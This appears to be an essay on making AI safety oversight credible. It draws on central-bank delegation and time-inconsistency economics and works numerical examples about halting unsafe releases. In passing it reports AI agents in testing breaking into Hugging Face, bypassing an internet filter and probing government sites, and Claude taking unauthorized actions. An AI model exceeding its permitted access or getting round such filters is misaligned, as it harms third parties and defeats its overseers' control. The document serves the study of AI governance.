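# Credible delegation of AI safety oversight to independent auditors and safety boards

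## Why a promise to stop an unsafe AI system may not be believed

In delegated safety oversight, a government or an AI company (the principal) gives a separate body (the delegate) the authority to make a decision about an AI system, or to carry out the inspection on which that decision is based. The delegate may be a public agency, an auditing firm or a board inside the company. Rules that protect the delegate from pressure, such as a fixed term of office, limits on dismissal or its own source of money, are called insulation.

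Principals often delegate because they lack time or expertise, but they may also delegate because nobody believes their promises. A promise is credible when others can see that the promiser will still want to keep it, or will be unable to break it, when the time comes. Many safety promises take the form "if the system turns out to be unsafe, we will stop it", and they have to be kept after somebody has built the system and customers have started to want it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best thing to do once others have acted on it.

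### Levees on a flood plain

The standard statement of the problem comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a government that picks whatever action is best at each date, given the situation at the time, can do worse than a government bound by a rule. This result does not depend on bad motives. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that complaints about a greedy despot are easy to understand, but that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households.

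One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for everyone if nobody built. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can work out that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer paying for levees to letting the houses flood. So people build houses and the government then builds levees, unless a law forbids building on the plain. Most people already recognize the same problem with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few would seriously propose that, because inventors would expect it and have less reason to invent.

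The proof for two periods is short. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's decisions, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of everyone else, and S the value of the whole to society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on g₂ as well as on g₁. Write x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂). By the second period x₁ has already happened, and a government that takes it as given chooses g₂ so that

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) = 0.

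The plan it would have wanted at the outset meets a longer condition, with this term added on the left:

(∂X₁/∂g₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The added term measures how the expectation of g₂ changed people's earlier decisions and how much that change benefited or harmed society. The two conditions agree only if this term is zero, either because expectations of g₂ do not affect early decisions or because changes in those decisions make no difference to society. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in this model is not short-sighted. It may weigh the entire future correctly, but in the second period it has no reason to count an influence on decisions people have already made.

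### A threat that the developer ignores

The same reasoning applies to AI, illustrated here with invented numbers. A developer is preparing to release a model. The release is worth 25 to the developer, and proper safety work would cost it 10. That work would reduce the expected harm to the public from 30 to 2. The government can halt the release, but the public would then lose benefits worth 40. The government announces that it will halt the release of any model whose developer skips the work.

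| What happens | Developer's gain | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work, then release | 25 − 10 = 15 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| No safety work, then release | 25 | 30 |
| No safety work, then a halt | 0 | 40 |

If the developer believed the threat, it would do the work, since 15 is better than nothing. But the last two rows show that once the unsafe model is finished, the government will allow its release, because release causes harm of 30 and stopping it means a loss of 40. The developer can predict this, so it skips the work and collects 25, and society bears 30 instead of 12.

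The developer would do the work even if it thought a halt was only moderately likely. If it put the chance of a halt at h, skipping the work would be worth 25(1 − h), which drops below 15 once h passes 0.4.

The threat to stop the system is hard to believe in this example because the expected harm, 30, is less than the loss from stopping, 40. If the expected harm were 50, the government would want to stop the system, and the threat would be believable on its own. The problem therefore arises with risks that are serious but smaller than the loss from stopping. It probably grows as more people come to depend on the systems, because that increases the loss. It also grows when nobody can say with confidence whether the expected harm is 30 or 50.

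### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Companies that promise to restrain themselves face a version of the same problem. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the policy's central promise as a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

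Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that no single firm could achieve some of the safeguards, such as a standard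 of security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. These promises are easier to believe than the old one because they apply when Anthropic has less to lose by keeping them.

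The critics mostly accept that the old pledge was unworkable, but they object that people relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collects earlier statements, including an Anthropic researcher's insistence that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. On this reading, Anthropic gained goodwill from an impression it did not correct, and is left with "no commitments, only statements of intent". Mowshowitz still thinks it was better for the company to admit this beforehand than to quietly break its word on the day of a release.

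Williams and Freund view the change more favourably. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they point out that earlier versions said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They also describe how the old pledge did harm. Because crossing a threshold could trigger very costly measures or a pause, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A promise to stop can therefore make the evidence meant to trigger it less reliable, at least when whoever makes the promise also judges the evidence.

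Anthropic's change of policy probably reflected both time inconsistency and new information. In Kydland and Prescott's model, a promise can be broken even if nothing new has come to light since it was made, whereas Anthropic says it learned a good deal about thresholds and politics. But Anthropic had anticipated competition before 2026, since the escape clause provided for it. A simpler worry for an outsider deciding whether to rely on the next promise is that the company controls changes to its own policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. By July 2026, Anthropic had listed four further versions in the policy's changelog.

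### Reputation instead of delegation

Reputation may also make a promise believable without delegation, since someone who makes promises repeatedly may keep them in order to be believed next time. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) works out how far this can go for a central bank. In the model, inflation π causes society a loss of (a/2)π², and each unit of inflation above what people expected brings a benefit of b, for example through lower unemployment. With no commitment, the bank chooses π = b/a. People foresee this, so there is no surprise and no benefit, and society bears a loss of b²/(2a). A binding rule of zero inflation would reduce that loss to zero.

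Now suppose the bank merely announces zero inflation. If people believe it, breaking its word gains it b²/2a today, which Barro and Gordon call the temptation. The penalty is that people distrust the bank for one period, which costs b²/2a a period later. The bank values that future cost at a fraction q of a present one, so the penalty, or enforcement, is q times b²/2a. Since q is below 1, the temptation always wins and the zero rule collapses. A laxer rule can hold. The best that reputation will support in the basic model is

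π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

Inflation is about a twentieth of its level without any commitment when q is 0.9, and a third when q is 0.5. Reputation provides some of the benefit of commitment, and how much depends on patience.

Suppose, in the AI example, that if a government fails to carry out its threat once, the next developer ignores the threat too, but later developers believe it again. Halting the system increases the government's loss now by 10, from 30 to 40. Failing to halt it increases society's loss in the next round by 18, from 12 to 30. Halting is at least as good as not halting if 18q is at least 10, that is, if q is at least about 0.56, so a patient government could manage without a delegate.

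However, several of the model's conditions may not hold for AI. Barro and Gordon note that their mechanism fails if everyone knows when the game will end, and a developer that expects one particular system to decide the race may see no later round worth protecting. They also expect q to fall in emergencies such as wars, which would make reputation weakest when the stakes are highest. Distrust must also last, because a promiser who could restore a lost reputation at once would have nothing to lose. Finally, people must be able to see when a promise is broken, which is harder with a training run that few outsiders can inspect than with a published inflation rate.

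### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI and two independent testing organizations each published an account of the incident. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until 28 August.

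The second pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and work in which they use tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

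These pauses are evidence against the claim that no leading company will ever stop, but they are weaker evidence that a company would keep a promise to stop. OpenAI acted after visible failures, when continuing would itself have damaged trust in the company. A promise to stop is harder to keep when the model is profitable and has not yet hurt anyone. A company can also pause without a pledge to do so. Anthropic had dropped its pledge in February and still paused some of its training environments. It told Axios that it did so to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes (the sealed-off environments in which agents run).

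Mowshowitz had said in advance that he would change his mind about Anthropic if it made a pause that was long and required a significant sacrifice. A two-week pause in one kind of training hardly meets that test. OpenAI's September pause comes closer because it has no fixed end, though OpenAI itself judges when the condition for resuming is met. Barro and Gordon's model gives another reason for caution. In one version, the policymaker shows restraint when doing so requires little sacrifice, which builds credibility to use when a surprise is most valuable. A series of modest pauses is as consistent with that strategy as with a settled willingness to stop.

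### Delegates who advise, inspect or decide

If a principal's reputation is not enough to make its promise believable, it can bring in someone else, and how much this helps depends on which powers it hands over. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets others advise, inspect and decide, which are the main options. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance, advises the board on changes to the policy. When the policy calls for outside reviewers, they read a nearly complete version of the company's Risk Report on its models and publish their criticism, but they cannot stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide, but when the company's case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

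An adviser changes little in the numerical example, because the government already knows that 12 is better than 30, and good advice cannot make it want to carry out a threat that would leave it 10 worse off. Advice helps when the principal lacks information or when the public will punish it for ignoring the advice.

An inspector does more, because inspection makes skipped safety work visible. Reputation depends on that visibility, and the finding can trigger a legal penalty if a law attaches one to it. The inspector also judges whether thresholds have been crossed, instead of leaving that to the party with a motive to find that they have not. But if the inspector only reports to the government, the government again compares 30 with 40, and the model is released.

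Delegating the decision changes who makes that comparison, but this achieves nothing if the delegate shares the government's priorities, since it too will prefer 30 over 40. The delegate must weigh harm more heavily than the government does, or work under a rule that leaves it no choice. It also needs enough independence that the government cannot take the decision back when the halt is due.

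## Handing the decision to someone with different priorities

The idea of appointing a delegate who weighs harm more heavily than the government does comes from the study of central banks. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, found that a society can benefit from choosing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society does. But he also found that a banker who cared only about inflation would do too little when a shock hurt the economy.

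### Rogoff's strict central banker

Suppose a central bank announces inflation of 2%, and workers believe it and sign contracts for a 2% wage rise. The bank is then tempted to create a little more inflation than it announced, because this lowers real wages, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2003). As in Barro and Gordon's model, people foresee this, and economists call the resulting extra inflation the inflation bias.

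To see what a stricter banker changes, let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected, and u unemployment measured from its normal level. Society's loss is

L = ½(u + k)² + ½θπ²,

where k is how far below normal society would like unemployment to be, and θ is the weight it puts on inflation. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, use the same loss function. Unemployment depends on surprise inflation and on a random shock s, such as a jump in oil prices:

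u = s − (π − πᵉ).

People set wages before the shock, and the banker acts after seeing it. Give the banker a weight w on inflation, which may differ from θ. Taking expectations as given, the banker minimizes the loss by choosing

π = (πᵉ + k + s)/(1 + w).

People know that the banker will do this and that shocks average out to zero, so they expect inflation of k/w. Putting that back in gives

π = k/w + s/(1 + w) and u = sw/(1 + w).

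The term k/w is the inflation bias, and a stricter banker makes it smaller. But a stricter banker also lets more of each shock through to unemployment, because w/(1 + w) rises with w. If σ² is the variance of the shocks, society's expected loss is

½[k² + σ²w²/(1 + w)²] + ½θ[k²/w² + σ²/(1 + w)²],

and its slope with respect to w is

σ²(w − θ)/(1 + w)³ − θk²/w³.

When the banker has the same priorities as society, w equals θ, the first term vanishes and the slope is negative, so a slightly stricter banker reduces society's loss. A small departure from the ideal response to shocks adds almost nothing to the loss, while the fall in the bias reduces it immediately. When w is very large, the slope is positive because the second term shrinks faster than the first, so a less strict banker would reduce the loss. The best weight is therefore above θ but finite. With θ, k and σ all equal to 1, it is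 about 3.24.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Variance of unemployment | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3.24 (the best choice) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The best weight rises with k²/σ², where k measures the strength of the temptation and σ the size of the shocks. A society that faces a strong temptation and small shocks should therefore pick a very strict banker, while one that faces large shocks should pick somebody closer to its own view.

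### A halt that the developer believes

In the halting example, an unsafe model would cause expected harm of 30 and halting it would cause a loss of 40, so the government allows its release and the developer skips the safety work. A delegate who weights harm m times as heavily as the government does would halt the unsafe model if 30m is more than 40, which means m must be above 4/3. The developer then does the safety work, and the loss to society falls from 30 to 12.

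The delegate must also be willing to release a safe model. Safety work leaves harm of 2, so the delegate releases the model only if 2m is less than 40, that is, if m is below 20. A stricter delegate would halt every model, safe or not, so the developer would have no reason to spend 10 on safety and society would lose 40, which is worse than having no delegate.

If safety work always succeeds, any m between 4/3 and 20 gives the same result, and the threat costs nothing because the delegate never has to carry it out. Suppose instead that the work fails with probability p and leaves the harm at 30. The delegate halts the model, although society would now prefer to release it. Society has paid 10 for the work and loses 40 from the halt, so the expected cost is

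12(1 − p) + 50p = 12 + 38p.

Without a delegate the cost is 30, so delegation benefits society only if p is below about 0.47. The developer does the safety work as long as its expected gain, 25(1 − p) − 10, is positive, which is true until p reaches 0.6. If p is between 0.47 and 0.6, the delegate gets the developer to work on safety, but society is worse off than it would be without the delegate.

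The delegate could do better by examining the developer's work as well as the finished model. If it halted only models whose developers had skipped the work, society would lose 10 + 30 instead of 50 when a developer did the work and the model still failed. The expected loss would be 12 + 28p, and delegation would be worthwhile for p up to about 0.64. This requires a delegate who can recognize neglect and is strict about it, since one who only dislikes harm will halt the model whether or not the developer did the work.

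### An override with a price

Another way to regain flexibility is to let the government overrule the delegate, but with a penalty for doing so. Susanne Lohmann proposed this for central banks in 1992. In her model, the government appoints a strict banker and can dismiss the banker if it accepts the penalty. In ordinary times the penalty is too high. When a very large shock arrives, the government would accept it, but the banker foresees this and gives way first, so the government seldom has to use the power.

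In the halting example, overruling the delegate normally reduces society's loss by 10, from 40 to 30. The threat to halt is empty unless an override penalizes the government by more than 10. Suppose the penalty is 20, perhaps because the government must win a public vote in the legislature. Now suppose hospitals depend on the system during an epidemic, and a halt would cause a loss of 90. An override would reduce that loss by 60, so the government would override, and a sensible delegate would let the system run without waiting for it to do so.

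Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, treats Lohmann's override as a kind of escape clause. He thinks central banks were too slow to use one in 2008, which made the recession deeper and longer. He also notes that Milton Friedman wanted to write a fixed rate of money growth into the US constitution. This would have been a mistake, because changes in how people pay for things later made the demand for money very unstable. A law that fixed one capability test for AI systems could become just as outdated.

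However, an override is riskier in AI oversight than in monetary policy. Wage-setters cannot cause an oil shock to make the central bank give way, but a developer has considerable influence over the cost of a halt. In the example, the government overrules the delegate once that cost passes 50. A developer could push it past 50 without an epidemic by signing up hospitals and banks quickly enough. An override is safer if it depends on events the developer cannot cause.

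### Does delegation only move the problem?

The case for delegation holds only if the government would back down when the halt was due, the delegate would not, and the government cannot easily take the power back.

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, doubted that a central bank must give in to the temptation to create surprise inflation. A bank that understands the problem can choose not to, even if nothing binds it. His better-known objection is that the government can take back the power it delegates. If a government promises to punish its central banker for inflation, it must carry out the punishment itself, even though it will want the inflation. McCallum concluded that such contracts do not remove the problem but "merely relocate it". Referees had raised a similar complaint when Rogoff tried to publish his own paper, telling him that an independent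 central bank was a "superficial veil" that the government could strip away whenever it liked.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the objection into a model. The government announces a penalty that its banker will pay for inflation, people form their expectations, and the government may then change the penalty before the banker acts. Changing it has a cost, to which the government gives a weight φ. Let B be the inflation that would occur with no delegation. As Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, restates the result, inflation with delegation is

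π = B/(1 + φΛ²),

where Λ is a number above 1 that grows with the government's concern for output and with the effect of surprise inflation on output. If Λ is 2 and φ is 1, inflation falls to a fifth of B. A higher cost of changing the arrangement lowers it further, but only an infinite cost brings it to zero.

So far this is fairly encouraging, since a fifth of the problem is much better than all of it. Jensen's finding about repeated dealings is less so. A patient government may keep its promises for the sake of its reputation, and in this model it can deliver zero inflation by itself if it values next year's costs at a fraction of at least 1/Λ of this year's, or 0.5 with the same numbers. Once it has delegated, the fraction it needs is

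(1 + φΛ²)/(Λ(1 + φΛ)),

or about 0.83. Delegation limits the damage that distrust can do, so the government has less to fear from losing people's trust, and it is more tempted to break its word.

The replies mostly concern how hard it is to undo delegation in practice. Rotondi quotes Persson and Tabellini, who answered that changing the institution needs to be difficult only while existing wage contracts run. For AI, the corresponding period is the time between the developer's decision to skip safety work and the release, which may be only months. A law that took two years to repeal might therefore be enough, but an order that one official could withdraw in an afternoon would not be. Alesina made the related point that dismissing a strict banker is harder than going back on an announcement. Legal limits on dismissal can make it harder still.

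Rotondi answers that Jensen left out the banker's reputation. If the banker announces a target and people believe the banker will meet it whatever the government does, the government gains less by changing the terms. Delegation can then work when changing the terms is difficult but still possible. *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, another reply to the same objection, finds that delegation can produce zero inflation under governments too impatient to achieve it alone. Both replies assume a lot about the delegate. A new AI agency starts with no reputation and may face its first hard case before it has earned one.

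Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, accepts more of McCallum's argument. He supposes that a government can bind itself only by passing a law, and that the law is as hard to repeal as it was to pass. This holds whether the law fixes a policy or hands the decision to an official. If the government knows the best policy in advance, delegation adds nothing, as McCallum thought. But if the best policy depends on facts nobody yet knows, an official can adapt to them, unlike a fixed law. This makes binding itself more worthwhile, so the government binds itself more tightly than it would to a fixed rule.

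AI fits the condition in Perino's argument rather well, because few people would claim to know today which test a model should have to pass in three years. But Perino assumes that the official feels none of the government's temptation. McCallum's objection seems right when the government can replace the delegate quickly and quietly, but it weakens as replacement takes longer or attracts more attention.

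### Whom governments appoint

Dziuda and Pflueger conclude that a politician who wants to be re-elected will choose a strict central banker, though a lenient one might seem the natural choice. In their model, the incumbent appoints a banker who will still be in office after the election. Voters judge the incumbent's competence from unemployment but know nothing about the challenger's. A strict banker makes it safer for voters to keep a mediocre government, by holding down the inflation that its policies would otherwise cause. Replacing the government becomes riskier, because the banker will do little to cushion the rise in unemployment if voters elect the challenger, who then does badly.

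The effect is easy to calculate, because their model uses the same equations as the derivation above, with the government's competence in place of the shock. Voters re-elect an incumbent whose competence is at least

k − √(k² + σ²w²/(1 + w)²),

where average competence is zero. With k and σ equal to 1, the bar is −0.12 if the banker has society's priorities and −0.41 if the banker cares only about inflation. An incumbent who wants nothing but office therefore chooses an infinitely strict banker. Dziuda and Pflueger find that the socially best banker is stricter than Rogoff's model implies, but not that strict.

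They also explain why politicians who appoint strict central bankers then pressure them. A strict banker lowers the inflation that voters expect after the election, but unexpected inflation before it would make the government look competent. Ronald Reagan supported Paul Volcker, a strict chairman of the Federal Reserve, and reappointed him in 1983, yet Volcker recalled being told that the president did not want interest rates to rise before an election.

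Dziuda and Pflueger looked at 91 elections in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998. Leaders were more likely to be re-elected where the central bank had a strict legal mandate for stable prices. A mandate one standard deviation stricter was associated with a 7.5 percentage point higher chance of re-election, and the pattern also appeared when the euro changed several countries' mandates at once. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect, since the euro arrived alongside other reforms. Their measure also covers only the bank's legal mandate, not how strict the appointed bankers were.

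*(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examines 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020, rating each governor's independence using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. Laws that gave central banks more independence did not lead to more independent governors. Where banks could set monetary policy on their own, stronger legal protection for governors was associated with more political appointments. Politicians who had lost control of the decision apparently tried to regain it by choosing the person who made it. This tendency was weaker in countries under outside scrutiny because they were joining the European Union or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund.

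The two studies measure different things, and a governor could be both loyal and strict. But Ioannidou and colleagues observed whom governments chose, so their study is the better guide to what might happen if an AI agency gained the power to halt a release. The mechanism in Dziuda and Pflueger's model is also hard to apply to AI oversight. A strict central banker makes an unknown challenger look riskier by refusing to soften economic shocks, but a strict AI overseer might not do anything similar. A government that created an agency with the power to halt releases might well fill it with people who would not use that power.

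### The record of independent central banks

Alesina and Summers compared industrial countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. This result favors delegation more than Rogoff's model does, because in that model a strict central banker makes unemployment less stable. Dziuda and Pflueger suggest that this effect doesn't show up because a strict banker also makes changes of government less frequent, which helps stabilize unemployment.

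Looking back in 2021, Rogoff used timing as evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation. As recently as 1992, 45 countries had inflation above 40%. One country after another then made its central bank more independent, and inflation fell around the world. He accepted that cheap imports from China and the spread of computers helped, but gave independence "the most important role by far".

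Countries that dislike inflation may create independent central banks and also keep inflation low for other reasons, so independence may not be the cause. Adam Posen argued in 1995 that an independent central bank also needs a coalition that wants low inflation and will defend the bank. He thought the financial industry provided this support. Rotondi notes that Posen's evidence is controversial. If Posen is right, though, an AI overseer would need supporters with money and influence who lose when AI systems cause harm. Insurers might be one such group, but they would have to care about that harm as much as bondholders care about inflation.

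Ioannidou and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of the person in charge. Governors whose independence was one standard deviation higher were associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a risk of a sovereign debt crisis 4.1 points lower. Again, the cause could run the other way, because governments may turn to political allies when inflation and debt are already troubling them. The researchers therefore looked at the days around each announcement and found that when a government named a more independent governor, its bonds gained about 0.12% over 11 days. The gain was small, but it is harder to explain by economic conditions that investors already knew about, and it suggests that they expected the choice of governor to matter.

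Central bank independence probably lowers inflation somewhat, at least when the government appoints people who will use it. The evidence that changing the law is enough by itself is much weaker.

### No inflation rate for AI harm

Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so anybody can see whether a central bank has met its target. Tucker (2020), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers this essential. He argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that a vague objective does not constrain the delegate, and that "committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all". The harm from an AI system has no agreed measure, so an overseer should expect the same trouble that Anthropic had with its ambiguous thresholds.

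Experience will correct mistakes only slowly. An expected harm of 30 might mean a 1% chance of a disaster with a harm of 3,000. A delegate who wrongly released ten such systems would see no disaster about nine times out of ten, and would probably look like a good judge of risk. Halting them would cause a visible loss of 40 each time, and the delegate could not point to anyone the halts had saved.

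This makes it hard to choose the right delegate, or to know afterwards whether the government did so. Central bankers usually have a long history of public comments on monetary policy, as Dziuda and Pflueger observe, so people can form a fair idea of how strict they will be. Few candidates to oversee AI have a comparable record of decisions. In the halting example, a delegate who counts harm double should stop the unsafe model. But if that delegate thinks the harm is 15 when it is really 30, they will double 15 to 30, compare that with 40, and release the model. An outsider could not easily tell whether the delegate had misjudged the harm or lacked resolve.

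Tucker's account of why a delegate keeps to its task also depends on visible results. He thinks unelected officials resist political pressure mainly because they want the respect of the public and their peers, which they earn by achieving the goals set for them in law. If nobody can see whether an AI overseer has reduced harm, it may earn respect by avoiding blame instead. This could push it towards approving every system while they all seem safe and halting them all after an accident.

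A narrower task would be easier to check. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989) studies tax audits, where a government may struggle to keep its promise to audit: if the threat of an audit makes people honest, auditing them afterwards looks like a waste of money. In the model, if the government hands audit policy to a manager and rewards the manager according to publicly observable totals, it can do as well as if it had bound itself completely. It cannot do as well by keeping the authority and promising to follow the same totals itself. For AI, such totals might include how many models an overseer inspected before release and how often a developer refused it access. An overseer judged on these figures would have good reason to carry out the inspections, but the figures would not show whether it judged the danger correctly.

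## Re-election pressure and when to shield an overseer from voters

Rogoff's central banker is useful because he dislikes inflation more than the government does. But a delegate who wants exactly what the public wants may also be useful, because she does not have to win an election. Elected officials sometimes choose what voters currently favour, against their own better information, to keep their jobs. Economists call this pandering. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) works out when the public does better with officials it cannot vote out.

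### Pandering in Maskin and Tirole's model

The model has two successive decisions, each between two actions. The public favours one action, which is best for it with probability p. Officials know which action is best for the public, but an official shares the public's aims only with probability c and otherwise wants the opposite. Voters cannot tell which kind of official they have. Officials want to hold office and to be remembered for making the choice they believe in.

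In Maskin and Tirole's model, the public can vote directly on each of two decisions. It can also give both to a politician, who must win re-election between them, or to a "judge", who cannot lose her job. Judges in this sense include appointed regulators.

Suppose the voters' favourite is right 70% of the time, and the politician values re-election more than making the choice she prefers. Voters re-elect her only if she picks their favourite, so she always does. She is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as a direct vote, even though she knows the answer. Voters also learn nothing about her, because both kinds of politician act the same way. After the election she no longer needs votes, so she does what she wants, as a judge does both before and after, and is right with probability c.

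| Average number of right decisions out of two | c = 0.6 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct votes | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Politician who panders | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Unelected official | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Politician who does not pander | 1.30 | 1.66 |

Shielding the official beats a direct vote only if c is above 0.7. The pandering politician is never the best choice, because she produces the same result as a direct vote followed by an unelected official.

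The last row describes a politician who cares more about the decision than about her job. She follows her own judgement, and voters replace her if she picks the unpopular action. Voters sometimes remove a politician who was right, but one who chose the unpopular action is less likely than a newcomer to share the public's aims, so the election still improves the second decision. Elections can also discipline politicians if voters can find out whether a decision was right.

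Whether a politician panders depends on the stakes. Let G be her gain from making the choice she prefers, R her gain from holding office, and b the weight she puts on the future. She panders if b(G + R) exceeds G. If G and R are both 1 and b is 0.9, re-election is worth 1.8 and she panders. If only the present decision were worth 2 to her, re-election would still be worth 1.8 and she would not pander. For this reason, Maskin and Tirole would leave the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to politicians.

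### Ill-informed voters, costly information and slow feedback

Maskin and Tirole favour unelected officials most when voters know little about the right action, when it is hard to find out, and when nobody learns for a long time whether the decision was right. The probability that voters are right, p, is closer to one half on technical questions and higher on familiar ones, which include most matters of basic values. If p is 0.55, an unelected official does better than a direct vote when the chance that the official shares the public's aims is more than 55%.

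When information is costly, re-election pressure also makes officials less willing to look for it. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 to an official (G = 1) and the popular choice is right with probability 0.7 (p = 0.7). An unelected official will pay up to 0.3 to learn the right answer, because there is a 30% chance it will change her choice. A politician gains less from learning it, since acting on an unpopular answer would lose her the job. If the investigation costs 0.15, a politician who shares the public's aims will pay for it only if re-election is worth less than half as much to her as the right choice. Re-election pressure gives her more reason to spend the money on opinion polls instead.

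The speed of feedback matters most in this example. Let f be the chance that voters learn before the election whether the decision was right, and suppose re-election is worth twice as much to the politician as her preferred choice. If f is below a quarter, she may pander as before. Above a quarter, she no longer panders fully, and above a half every politician makes the right choice, even one who dislikes it, because the voters will probably find out. With c at 0.8, the politician then makes an average of 1.8 right decisions out of two, compared with 1.6 for the unelected official.

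Voters see some AI failures sooner than others. People learned of the break-in at Hugging Face within days, and a politician who had approved the tests involved could have lost votes over it at the next election. A system that might cause a rare disaster will probably still seem harmless on election day. Shielding an official from voters therefore makes more sense when the risk is a rare disaster than when failures are frequent and visible.

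An alternative is to speed up the feedback. Maskin and Tirole discuss independent evaluation boards, such as the US General Accounting Office, which report on elected officials without sharing their power. Such reports discipline only officials who can lose their jobs, so the person who decides should face voters. The evaluator probably shouldn't face them, because an evaluator who pandered would be unlikely to expose pandering by others. For AI, an independent inspector would examine the systems and an elected official would decide what to do about the findings.

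### Which tasks suit bureaucrats

Maskin and Tirole's judge answers to nobody. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) instead assumes that a senior bureaucrat wants to look competent to her peers and possible employers. She benefits from every improvement in her apparent ability, whereas a politician only has to do well enough to be re-elected.

In the model, results depend on ability, effort and luck, and nobody can observe the three separately. Let A be the variance of ability among possible officials and N the variance of luck. If the disutility of effort is half its square, and talent and office are valued equally, the bureaucrat's effort is A/(A + N) and the politician's is about 0.4/√(A + N).

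| Variance of ability | Variance of luck | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

When people differ greatly in ability, good results are strong evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat works hard to produce them. The politician works less, because her effort has less influence on whether she is re-elected. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit difficult technical tasks. In the United Kingdom, for instance, politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it.

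The last row is less favourable to an independent AI overseer. Alesina and Tabellini stress that luck weakens the incentives of both officials, but in their formulas it weakens the bureaucrat's faster. The results of an overseer who guards against rare disasters will depend mostly on luck, so concern for her reputation may not make her work hard. They do suggest that a bureaucrat's peers can judge technical work better than voters can. This would help only if other specialists could see enough of the overseer's work to judge it.

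When a decision determines who gains and who loses, the politician in a three-voter version of the model gives half of the benefits to each of two voters and nothing to the third, since two votes are enough to win. Voters who do not know in advance which side they will be on would prefer a bureaucrat if they could instruct her to be fair and trust her to obey. But fairness is often hard to write into instructions, and a bureaucrat who divided the benefits arbitrarily could be worse than the politician. Politicians also want to keep these decisions because they can use them to win elections. Alesina and Tabellini add, from a companion paper, that politicians are preferable when flexibility is valuable, when the losers need compensation, and when time inconsistency is unlikely to be a problem.

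### The risk of an incompetent technocrat

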